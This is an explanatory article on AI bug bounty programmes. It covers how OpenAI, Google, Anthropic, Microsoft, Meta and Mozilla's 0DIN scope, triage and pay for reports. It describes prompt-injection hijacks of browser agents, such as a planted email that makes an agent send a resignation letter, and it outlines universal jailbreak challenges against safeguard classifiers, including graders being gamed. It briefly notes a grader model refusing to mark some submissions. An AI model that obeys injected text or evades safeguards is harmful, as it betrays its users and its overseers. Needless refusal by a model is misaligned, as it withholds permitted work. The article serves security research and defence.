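# Bug bounty programmes for AI systems

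## What a bug bounty is, and what counts as a flaw in an AI system

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in a company's products under published rules. Software companies ran such programmes for years before today's AI products appeared, and AI developers have copied them, along with most of their vocabulary. Developers pay because they would rather hear about a flaw from a researcher than from an attacker. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, now offers up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

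The people who search for flaws work independently. They choose their own targets and hours, and the developer owes them nothing until a report qualifies. OpenAI (2023) addressed its first invitation to security researchers, technology enthusiasts and "ethical hackers", meaning people who break into systems with permission. Developers often run their programmes through a platform. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, both founded in 2012, host the rules, take in reports and handle payments for many companies. OpenAI uses Bugcrowd, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) uses HackerOne, and Google runs its own programme. Some programmes are open to anyone, while others admit only invited researchers.

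A company can also hire a firm for red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. The firm is paid whether or not it finds any. A bounty pays only for results, so the researcher risks searching for nothing. For researchers who use AI tools, that risk includes the token cost, which is what they pay an AI company for the model use in a search. A drawback for the developer is that a lack of bounty reports about a component may mean only that nobody examined it, whereas a hired team can confirm that it looked and found nothing.

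Many companies accept reports without paying for them, through what is called a vulnerability disclosure programme. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the published policies of 264 AI vendors. About 40% ran a bounty, 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme, and 36% had no public channel for reports.

### The path of a report

Every programme has a scope, the list of systems it covers and kinds of flaw it will pay for. A researcher who finds something that seems in scope writes a report and normally attaches a proof of concept, a demonstration that someone can exploit the flaw. Staff at the platform or the developer then triage the report, which means checking whether it is real, new and in scope, and how severe the flaw is.

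A report of a flaw that someone else has already reported is a duplicate and usually earns nothing. In its programme rules, OpenAI promises credit to the first person to report "a unique vulnerability that leads to a code or configuration change". Nearly all the difficulties with jailbreaks described below come from deciding whether a jailbreak meets some part of that condition.

The valid-report rate is the share of submitted reports that describe a real flaw. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives a stricter measure, the share of reports that led a product team to make a change. In the first year, this was about one in six of more than 140 reports on generative AI products. This measure excludes real flaws that nobody repaired.

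Researchers also need protection, since probing a company's servers without permission can lead to a lawsuit or criminal charges. Many programmes therefore offer safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow the rules.

### Three kinds of flaw

An AI product consists of a trained model and a good deal of ordinary software around it, such as a website, user accounts, a payment system and interfaces that let other programs use the model. A security vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone read, change or do something without authorisation. For example, a fault in a chatbot's account system could let one customer open another customer's stored conversations. Replacing the model would not fix this fault, because it is in the surrounding software.

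OpenAI's programme began with flaws of this sort. *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023) listed authentication, payments, programming interfaces and plug-ins among the things hunters were to examine. Whether something counts as a flaw can depend on a small difference. For example, OpenAI treats ChatGPT's ability to run code inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, as a feature, but if a researcher gets code to run outside the sandbox, that is a security vulnerability.

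Prompt injection is text planted in material an AI agent reads, which makes the agent act for the attacker instead of the user. An agent is a model that takes actions as well as writing replies. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an agent that views web pages, clicks and types inside the user's browser. The attacker's text can be in a website, a document or an email (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

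In a demonstration by OpenAI, for example, an automated attacker that the company had built for testing planted an email in a user's inbox. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, when the agent later went through the inbox to draft an out-of-office reply, it followed the email's hidden instructions and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. The attack didn't require a stolen password because the agent already had permission to send mail. The Decoder points out that the same permissions could extend to transferring money or deleting files.

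A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer has trained it to refuse or set up a filter to block. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a toxic gas, then give instructions when the user rewords the request. The filter is often a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks forbidden content. Most jailbreaks work for a narrow set of requests, but developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work across many forbidden requests.

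Prompt injection and jailbreaking are easy to confuse because both use words to make a model do something its developer did not want. The difference is that a prompt injection harms the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and any victim is someone else. Google made this distinction in its October 2023 criteria, which Dark Reading reprinted. A prompt injection was in scope if the victim could not see it and it changed the victim's account, while a jailbreak in one's own session was out of scope.

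Programmes are less consistent in how they label attacks than in how they separate security flaws from content problems. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported in October 2025 that Google's revised rules excluded prompt injections and jailbreaks but covered attacks that modify a victim's account or leak a victim's data. Google probably pays for reports of attacks that cause harm, whatever the technique, and treats an injection that harms nobody as a content problem.

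Other vendors sort flaws in roughly the same way. The policies that Piao and colleagues collected put flaws defined by a broken security goal, such as unauthorised access to data, in scope in 29 of 32 mentions (91%), prompt injection in 10 of 14 (71%), and jailbreaking in 3 of 11 (27%). The ordering is clear enough, although the numbers are small and only 48 of the 264 vendors mentioned AI flaws at all.

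### Why jailbreaks fit the bounty model badly

OpenAI excluded the model's behaviour from its programme when it launched in April 2023. Pringle reported the next day that incorrect or malicious content did not qualify. OpenAI's stated reason, as worded in its rules in late 2025, is that model-safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI asked people to report them through a feedback form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

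When someone reports an ordinary software bug, an engineer finds the faulty lines, changes them, and reruns the proof of concept to check that it fails. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a paper on how AI red teaming relates to traditional red teaming, notes that small code changes are often enough. A trained model's refusals come from an enormous number of numerical weights that training has adjusted together, not from rules that someone wrote, so a jailbreak can't be traced to faulty lines. Each reported jailbreak is one example of a broader tendency. The developer can train the model to refuse that particular input, but a differently worded version may still work.

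*Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a paper on fully transparent language models, reviews repairs short of full retraining, such as fine-tuning (a round of additional training), and finds them unreliable. Sometimes they only hide the weakness better. Being certain that a weakness is gone would require retraining from scratch, which costs too much to do after every report. Even that may not stop jailbreaks, since a model retrained by similar methods could have different weaknesses of the same sort. The paper also notes that a patch protects software users who install it, while someone misusing a jailbroken model has no reason to install one. This matters most for models people can download, since a developer that hosts its own model can update it for everyone.

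Triage is also difficult because a model's output varies between attempts, even under identical conditions. Google describes staff who cannot tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour appears once in a hundred tries. If the behaviour does appear at that rate and the tries are independent, someone who repeats the input 50 times has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of never seeing it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 300 tries. For a behaviour that appears half the time, five tries are enough. Small differences between related models, or a change in training, can also make an issue disappear and later return.

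Duplicate reports are also a problem. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it found no good rule for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same. If every rewording counts as new, the developer must pay for each one, and Google thinks the supply may be infinite; if they all count as one known weakness, only the first researcher is paid. The developer may also learn little from a new example. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios that people broadly accept that all deployed models are "jailbreakable to some extent" (*Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*).

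Severity is also hard to judge, because a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who typed it, and any resulting harm happens later and elsewhere.

The exclusion rests less on OpenAI's argument that nobody can fix these flaws directly than the argument's prominence suggests. Piao and colleagues recorded the reasons vendors gave for declaring AI flaws of any kind out of scope. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five cited poor reproducibility, and only two said they could not patch the flaw. OpenAI also considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", yet OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of it if the attack works at least half the time. A hijacked agent has an identifiable victim, and the developer can change the product around the model, for instance by having the agent ask before it sends an email.

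A developer can also make jailbreaks fit a bug bounty better by changing which ones it pays for. Anthropic's *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024) defines a universal jailbreak as one that gets the model to answer a defined number of specific harmful questions, so reviewers have a test to apply to each submission. This approach also focuses the search on a system of safeguards, and a developer can retrain parts of that system, such as a classifier, without changing the main model. OpenAI's objection is strongest for isolated jailbreaks of a model without surrounding safeguards.

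Piao and colleagues found that just 5% of vendors accepted reports of content-safety problems, although discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of publicly reported AI incidents involving the vendors they matched. The true mismatch may be smaller, because the incident database relies heavily on press coverage, which features offensive output more than quiet intrusions. Piao and colleagues do not recommend bounties for these problems, but ask vendors to track them by other means. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, describe Google's version of that policy, in which users report unsafe content through the product itself. The product records the model version and context that staff need for long-term safety training across the whole model.

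### How scope widened

Bounties for the behaviour of AI systems are older than ChatGPT. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting AI flaws, traces them to Twitter's 2021 bounty for bias in its image-cropping algorithm. Programmes for large language models began more narrowly. From April 2023, OpenAI paid only for security vulnerabilities. That October, Google (2023) published criteria for its generative AI products that made some prompt injections eligible. In August 2024 Anthropic, which already ran an invite-only bounty for model-safety issues, invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in safeguards it had not yet released. OpenAI opened a public programme for AI abuse in March 2026, covering hijacked agents and other harms that need not involve a security vulnerability. Its terms still follow the company's 2023 reasoning. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes OpenAI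 as saying that the goal is "to reward for bug fixes" and that it cannot pay for general product improvements. The public programme excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI addresses in private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risk.

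## How a report becomes a payment

Most reports earn nothing. Meta received nearly 10,000 reports in 2024 and paid for nearly 600 of them, or about 6%, according to its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). Those figures cover all of Meta's products, but a report about an AI product goes through much the same checks in triage. If the report passes, engineers fix the flaw and the company decides what to pay.

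To illustrate these checks with an invented report, suppose a researcher finds that hidden text on a web page makes ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, forward the user's latest email to a stranger when the user asked only for a summary of the page. She tests this with two accounts of her own, one for the victim and one for the stranger, and it works in 11 of 20 trials.

### Scope

OpenAI runs two public programmes. The Security Bug Bounty pays for security vulnerabilities. Under its late-2025 rules, it does not pay for the content of prompts and responses unless there is also a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service in scope. The Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI announced on 25 March 2026, covers AI abuse.

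The invented report belongs in the Safety programme's category for agents, which covers prompt injections that make a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The category also covers OpenAI agents that perform forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, and other harmful actions if the researcher can show plausible and material harm. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists Atlas, the coding agent Codex and connectors among the products covered. Connectors link an agent to services such as email and file storage, and many use a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* says a faulty MCP link can cause harm such as actions under someone else's account.

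Another category covers OpenAI's proprietary information. OpenAI usually does not pay for reports about what a model writes, but it may pay for one if the output reveals confidential material about the model's reasoning.

The account and platform integrity category of OpenAI's Safety programme covers ways to bypass the controls that block automated use, assess whether an account is trustworthy, and enforce suspensions and bans. A method that lets a banned user back in would qualify. OpenAI wants flaws that give users access to features or data beyond their permissions, such as a stranger's files, reported to its Security programme instead.

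A report submitted to the wrong OpenAI programme is not necessarily rejected. OpenAI's safety and security teams both triage submissions and can move a report between the Safety and Security programmes, depending on its scope and on who owns the affected system. The transfer can affect the reward, since the Safety programme's maximum at launch was $7,500, far below the Security programme's.

Ordinary jailbreaks fail at this step. OpenAI's examples are jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or give information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI has a separate, invitation-only programme for biology jailbreaks, which became permanent in July 2026, as NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* reported.

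The invented report passes because an outsider planted the text and a user lost private mail.

### Reproduction and the 50% rule

OpenAI accepts a hijack only if it is "reproducible at least 50% of the time". The announcement doesn't specify how many trials to run. The researcher's hijack succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, or 55%, so her report meets that threshold as written.

The estimate is very uncertain, though. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 34% to 74%. If the attack worked 40% of the time, 20 trials would still produce ten or more successes about 24% of the time. At that rate, someone who ran three batches of 20 and reported only the best would reach the threshold 57% of the time.

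An honest report can also fail through bad luck. If the true success rate is 55%, a staff member who repeats the 20 trials has a one in four chance of seeing fewer than ten successes.

To put the whole 95% confidence interval above 50%, the researcher needs an observed success rate greater than 0.5 + 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), where *n* is the number of trials. With 20 trials, that means at least 15 successes. If her observed rate is 55%, she needs about 385 trials. OpenAI doesn't ask for this proof, and its staff probably repeat an attack far fewer times. It would still be wise for a researcher whose result is close to the threshold to report every trial, including the failures.

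The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. An agent that remembers an earlier attempt may behave differently in the next one. Google says that differences in a model's initial instructions and attacks spread over several messages are further complications.

The 50% threshold is a poor measure of danger. If 1,000 agents read a page whose hidden text works 30% of the time, the attacker hijacks about 300 of them, yet the attack falls below the threshold. A better argument for the threshold is that it helps staff tell whether a fix has worked. If an attack used to succeed 55% of the time and the fix did nothing, the attack would fail five times in a row only about 2% of the time. An attack that succeeded 10% of the time would do so 59% of the time without any fix.

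Other programmes require reproducible reports without giving a percentage. Under Anthropic's public HackerOne policy of 7 May 2026, researchers must supply a working proof of concept, and a report earns nothing if it lacks the detail staff need to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic may close false or purely theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI tools. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on 20 October 2026, requires the flaw to work on the product's latest version. Microsoft also asks for the conversation's ID, which should help its staff find the exchange.

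A chatbot can also mislead researchers by claiming to have run a command when it has only written plausible output. OpenAI and Microsoft exclude such cases. A researcher who believes she has escaped OpenAI's sandbox must attach output that identifies the machine. OpenAI publishes what that output looks like inside the sandbox so that she can compare the two.

### Duplicates

A correct report can still arrive too late, because Anthropic pays only for the first one it receives, provided that its staff can fully reproduce it. A hurried report with missing steps may therefore lose its place to a better one. For the researcher with 11 successes in 20 trials, running hundreds more would strengthen her evidence but give others time to submit their reports. This risk has grown. Google's *Expanding Transparency*, from November 2026, puts the number of duplicates at 15 times what the company saw in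 2023.

Anthropic also pays a single bounty for all vulnerabilities that come from one underlying issue. For prompt injection, what counts as a duplicate under such a rule depends heavily on how staff describe the cause. If they decide the cause is that the agent obeys text on web pages, almost every injection duplicates the first one. If they decide it is that the agent can forward mail without asking, only reports that exploit this permission are duplicates.

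A developer's plans to fix a flaw can have the same effect. In May 2026 Anthropic was reworking the step at which Claude Code, its coding agent, asks permission to run commands. It still welcomed reports of ways around this step but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the rework would fix them. Microsoft similarly excludes vulnerability patterns for which it is already investigating broad mitigations. Researchers can do little to check such decisions. Under its rules as of April 2026, Meta need not share details of the earlier report.

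Meta may pay for a later report of a flaw if it shows that the flaw remains or is worse than staff first judged. Meta's loyalty scheme, the *Hacker Plus Program*, keeps a signal-to-noise ratio for each researcher. Duplicates of other people's reports do not affect this ratio.

0DIN, a programme in which Mozilla buys reports about other companies' models, can pay several researchers for the same flaw. Under terms updated on 2 October 2026, researchers who report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within seven days split the bounty. For a low-severity flaw, the first report earns the full bounty, the second 50% and the third 20%, so Mozilla may pay 170% of the bounty for one flaw. Researchers therefore lose less if someone else reports the flaw while they are still checking their result.

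### Severity

OpenAI first rates a finding using the Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy, Bugcrowd's standard scheme for ranking flaws by type. It may then change the rating based on how likely an attack is and how much harm it could do at OpenAI. OpenAI promises a detailed explanation if it lowers the rating. Findings with the lowest rating, which Bugcrowd calls P5 or informational, earn nothing.

Meta separates reports that describe no valid security issue from "informative" ones, which describe an issue with little or no risk. Meta's *Payout guidelines* set a maximum payment for each type of flaw, and staff deduct from it for circumstances that reduce the danger. Under its Copilot programme, Microsoft pays for flaws it rates moderate, important or critical. Its separate programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, open to participants in a hacking event in February and March 2026, paid nothing for moderate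 flaws.

Staff could reasonably disagree about how to rate the invented report. Private mail leaves the victim's account without the victim's consent, which supports a high rating. But the victim must have given the agent access to a mailbox and must send the agent to the attacker's page, and each success exposes only one message. The 55% success rate may matter again, since OpenAI takes likelihood into account.

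### Fix and payment

The Safety programme follows the Security programme's rules, including credit for reports that lead to a change in the product, and adds some of its own. For example, OpenAI may pay case by case for flaws outside the listed categories if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition restates OpenAI's earlier objection to model-safety reports as a requirement that individual reports can meet.

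The invented report fits a listed category, so it does not depend on this test, but a clear remedy would still help. SecurityWeek reports that the programme pays its highest rewards for consistently reproducible, high-severity issues whose reports include recommended steps or mitigations. The researcher could suggest that Atlas ask the user before forwarding any mail. A report that a model is too trusting of what it reads would also be true, but it would give engineers nothing specific to change.

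A developer may also decide that the product works as intended and only the documentation needs changing. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a security risk, but Microsoft's event programme excluded such reports.

Passing every check doesn't guarantee payment, because companies keep the final decision. They also differ on which version of the rules applies. According to Pogorelec, when OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, it applied the new ranges to pending reports and topped up awards from the previous 30 days. Anthropic judges each report under the policy in force when the researcher disclosed the flaw. Researchers also have to claim their awards. Under its *Terms & conditions*, Meta cancels payouts that aren't claimed within six months.

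### How the other programmes differ

Google has handled abuse and security reports together since 6 October 2025, when Kotsovinos and Flynn announced its AI Vulnerability Reward Program. According to SecurityWeek, one panel reviews each report and grants the highest reward available under either category, so a researcher does not lose money by choosing the wrong one. Google counts an issue as AI-related only if interaction with a generative AI system is integral to it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A similar attack on a Google product would probably count as sensitive data exfiltration, one of the types Google lists.

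Microsoft would also have reason to accept such an attack on Copilot, because it excludes prompt injection only when there is no security impact on users other than the attacker. The outcome at Anthropic is less predictable, because its public programme covers infrastructure and code, and the policy does not mention prompt injection. A researcher would do best to show a fault in the software around the model, such as a permission check that fails. Meta asks for privacy or security issues integral to its language models, and its examples concern extracting training data.

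0DIN works differently because Mozilla cannot repair the products it pays people to examine. Mozilla recommends that the researcher first send an abstract of the finding. Within three business days, staff say whether it is in scope and what it might earn, and the researcher can then decide whether to submit the details. Validation normally takes up to two weeks. Mozilla pays within 30 days of reaching a contract with the researcher, and tries to contact the affected company only after that agreement. Payment therefore doesn't depend on the company fixing anything, so 0DIN can buy jailbreaks that most developers exclude from their public programmes.

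0DIN's *Program Scope* included Atlas in its April 2026 list of applications, so the researcher could have considered selling the invented report to 0DIN instead. She could not expect to sell it twice, since 0DIN wants findings that nobody has reported before. 0DIN also limits what it buys for particular models. In its June 2026 list of models, it refused jailbreaks about illicit substances for Claude models and, for nearly every listed model, did not pay for extracting the hidden instructions.

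| Programme | Source and date of rules | Accepts | Excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | OpenAI, late 2025 | Security vulnerabilities in services in scope | Model content without a verifiable security impact; code running inside the sandbox |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | OpenAI, March 2026 | Agent hijacks that work at least half the time; other harmful agent actions; exposed proprietary information; evasion of account and platform controls | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses without demonstrable harm |
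| Anthropic on HackerOne | Anthropic, May 2026 | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code, with a working proof of concept | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations; denial of service; social engineering |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Infosecurity Magazine and SecurityWeek, October 2025 | Rogue actions, sensitive data exfiltration, phishing enablement and model theft | Jailbreaks and content-safety problems |
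| Microsoft Copilot | Microsoft, October 2026 | Vulnerabilities of moderate or higher severity, including those in components | Injections that affect only the attacker; leaked system prompts; content problems; flaws in OpenAI's models |
| Meta | Meta, April 2026 | Security and privacy flaws in its products and language models | Social engineering; denial of service; most flaws in third-party apps |
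| Mozilla 0DIN | 0DIN, October 2026 | Jailbreaks and other flaws in widely used models; injections that cause unauthorised actions in applications | Flaws already reported or public; flaws that do not affect the latest generation of a model |

### Flaws in a supplier's software

AI developers rely on a lot of software they did not write, including open-source libraries, hosted services and the tools that agents connect to. A flaw in any of it can expose the developer. In July 2026, for example, researchers from the start-up Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal code through the third-party software behind its community forum and a misconfigured OpenAI login, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. The forum software relied on an outdated image library, so the attack involved the work of three organisations.

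Developers have some good reasons for leaving suppliers' flaws out of scope. The supplier is usually best placed to repair the code, and if every customer paid for the same flaw, one discovery in a popular library could earn hundreds of bounties. A developer also can't give permission to attack someone else's computers. Meta's terms do not authorise tests of sites and apps that third parties control, and OpenAI requires anyone testing for MCP risks to follow the terms of any outside services involved.

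There is a case for paying for reports of a flaw in a supplier's component, at least when it seriously affects the developer's own service. Attackers will use whichever route is open, so the flaw puts the developer's users at risk even though it is in another company's product. The developer also chose the component, and can usually update it, isolate it or stop using it without waiting for the supplier.

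Microsoft follows that approach for Copilot, covering third-party and open-source components in the service if the report shows a qualifying security impact on Copilot. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* describes a wider expansion of Microsoft's bounties to third-party code. Microsoft's event programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot was stricter and excluded flaws in shared platform technologies such as the Apache web server.

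Anthropic's public policy is more restrictive. It excludes dependency hijacking, in which an attacker takes over or replaces a package that other software downloads. It also excludes widely publicised zero-days (flaws that become known before a patch exists) until a patch has been available for 30 days. The delay probably stops researchers from checking every company for a newly announced flaw and claiming rewards before the companies can install the patch. Under another clause, Anthropic decides case by case on public zero-days patched less than seven days ago, but it does not explain how the two rules fit together. Anthropic may pay the researcher $100 if it coordinates a third party's fix.

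Meta accepts reports about third-party apps that connect to its services only if the researcher found the flaw by passively watching data sent to or from her own device, or had the third party's authorisation. The flaw must also have a potential impact on Meta's systems or user data, and Meta generally pays only if it could affect more than 200,000 Facebook users. Meta may pay even if the third party has already done so. It will not reward problems with causes outside its control, such as a flaw in Android, even though many Facebook users have Android phones.

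OpenAI's original programme in 2023 let researchers examine the channels through which OpenAI shared data with outside providers, according to Fortune (2023). That covered OpenAI's connection to a supplier, but not necessarily a fault in the supplier's own code.

If the developer refuses a report, the researcher can try the supplier, but the supplier may not be paying either. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities through the bounty for its own open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) attributes this to a flood of invalid automated reports. Google may still take some of these flaws through its Cloud programme, and points researchers to its other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements. However, a March 2025 copy of Google's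 *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excludes third-party websites, including some that carry Google's brand.

A researcher can improve her chances by focusing her report on how the supplier's flaw affects the developer and using the underlying bug to explain that effect. If an attack uses several flaws in sequence, Anthropic lets her put them in one report when she needs the whole chain to demonstrate the impact. She may have to go further into the developer's systems to prove that impact, but the rules limit how far she can go. Anthropic allows only the exploitation needed to show that a flaw exists. Meta forbids researchers from exploiting a flaw to demonstrate additional risk, such as access to sensitive company data, and asks them to check with it first if they are unsure whether a step is allowed.

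## Bounties for defeating a model's safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties, but each runs a separate programme that pays tens of thousands of dollars for a universal jailbreak. Researchers apply to join and all attempt the same test, so the developer decides in advance what a successful attack must achieve.

### The design

The developer chooses a short list of questions that its model should refuse to answer, usually about biological or chemical weapons. Entrants try to get answers while the safeguards are running, and the top prize is for a single technique that works on the whole list.

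*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks. Someone without scientific training who wanted to make a weapon would need detailed answers at many steps and could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose this person has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, a figure the paper bases on its most successful participant. If the chances are independent, the person gets all ten answers about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle because the technique that works at one step also works at the others.

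A bounty programme also needs a way to judge whether an answer is detailed enough to count. For its first trial, Anthropic put the questions to an unrestricted model, which had been trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse, and used its answers to produce a marking scheme for each question. A language model then scored the entrants' answers against these schemes. An answer passed if it earned at least half the unrestricted model's average score.

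This grader is a weak point in the design because a high score does not guarantee a useful answer. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mainly exploited the grading, and that many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than the unrestricted model's. A pass may therefore overstate the danger. The grader can also miss harmful answers that its marking scheme does not cover.

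Developers vet entrants because the questions and any working jailbreak are sensitive. For the first trial, Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement. Vetting makes leaks less likely, but the entrants are then not representative of the people who might attack the model. Both companies require a confidentiality agreement in their current programmes.

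### Anthropic's first trial

In August 2024, Anthropic announced its first trial of a bounty for defeating a model's safeguards, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The target was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype safeguard classifiers on its inputs and outputs. The trial used a list of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Of the people invited, 183 participated actively, which Anthropic defined as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they spent more than 3,000 hours over two months. The best estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Researchers based this estimate on usage logs calibrated against the hours participants reported, so it could be too high if participants exaggerated.

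Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports participants submitted contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail the unrestricted model gave. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions by that standard. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant got answers to more than six across all of their reports.

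The safeguards were still far from perfect. Anthropic paid out $95,000, of which almost $3,000 was for completing surveys about hours and most was for partial success. Participants got past the safeguards on the hardest question in four reports and on the easiest in more than 30.

One bounty report initially seemed to describe a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in the software that delivered the model's answers. The error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the output classifier had correctly flagged harmful text. A bounty aimed at model behaviour can therefore uncover an ordinary software bug.

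The prototype achieved its result partly by blocking about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, most of which was presumably harmless. Nobody could defeat a classifier that blocked every message, so participants' failure to break the safeguards means little without the refusal rate.

Anthropic then built a more practical version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 4.4% succeeded against this version, compared with 86% against the model without classifiers. The 183 participants had not attacked this version, so their failure was not evidence about its security.

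### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to get past the classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons. On the third day, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

According to Anthropic, the 339 participants who passed at least one question had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. In all, 13,960 people tried it, with more than 800,000 chats.

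Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants did so in the last two, and they shared $55,000:

- Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, passed with a universal jailbreak.
- Valen Tagliabue was the first to pass all eight levels, but the technique was not universal.
- Hunter Senft-Grupp used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions.
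- Andres Aldana also passed every level without a universal jailbreak.

The two entrants without a universal or borderline jailbreak each used several jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The advertised prizes totalled $30,000, and Anthropic chose to pay another $25,000 to the two entrants who cleared every level without winning either prize.

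The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned from the grader almost at once whether an answer was good enough, but a real attacker would have to follow the answer's instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could update them and investigate users who repeatedly triggered them.

The grader, a Claude model, occasionally made the challenge harder by refusing to mark submissions. It refused about 1% of them overall and 10% on one question. Anthropic estimated that a better grading process would have changed 0.26% of the results, and it regraded the work of the two people who were one question short of finishing.

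### Later rounds

Anthropic (2025) ran another invitation-only bounty until 18 May 2025, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 22 May it moved participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media and other public sites, as long as the jailbreaks produced information about biological threats.

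*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four classifier systems that Anthropic tested through bounties with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. Each test had eight questions. The researchers called a jailbreak "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five at the half-detail threshold; the universal jailbreaks in the table below got answers to all eight. The older system checked inputs and outputs separately, while the exchange classifier checked each output together with the input that produced it. The other two systems used a low-compute first check and sent suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

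| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks found through the bounty |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | None |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The production version withstood about 1,736 hours of attempts to defeat its safeguards while refusing 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype. The lower refusal rate meant that Anthropic could use the later system in a product without annoying most of its customers.

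The evidence that the production version is harder to break is weaker. At the older system's rate of universal jailbreaks per attempt, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.1 on average. Under a Poisson model, which treats discoveries as independent events at a constant rate, the chance of finding none would be 32%. The same calculation for high-risk jailbreaks gives an average of 3.7 discoveries and about a 12% chance of one or fewer. The production version may well be stronger, but these counts alone do not establish it.

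Between rounds, Anthropic also changed the rules. For the two-stage and production systems, it raised the top prize to $35,000, moved prize money from partial jailbreaks to universal ones, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave entrants the old questions with their marking schemes. These changes probably helped entrants, so their failure reflects somewhat better on the safeguards.

Participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system. However, Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that other expert red-teamers did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

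### Anthropic's present programme

Anthropic runs a continuing bug bounty programme for the classifiers that protect its released models. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, it pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Payments increase with the detail and accuracy of the answers, and Anthropic makes the final decision.

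Researchers can apply at any time. Those accepted receive the questions and free access to a copy of the newest model with its live classifiers, and can submit findings whenever they like. Anthropic sometimes runs narrower tests of classifiers it has not yet released. It also wants to learn whether its monitoring detects the attacks, which would matter even if an attack succeeded.

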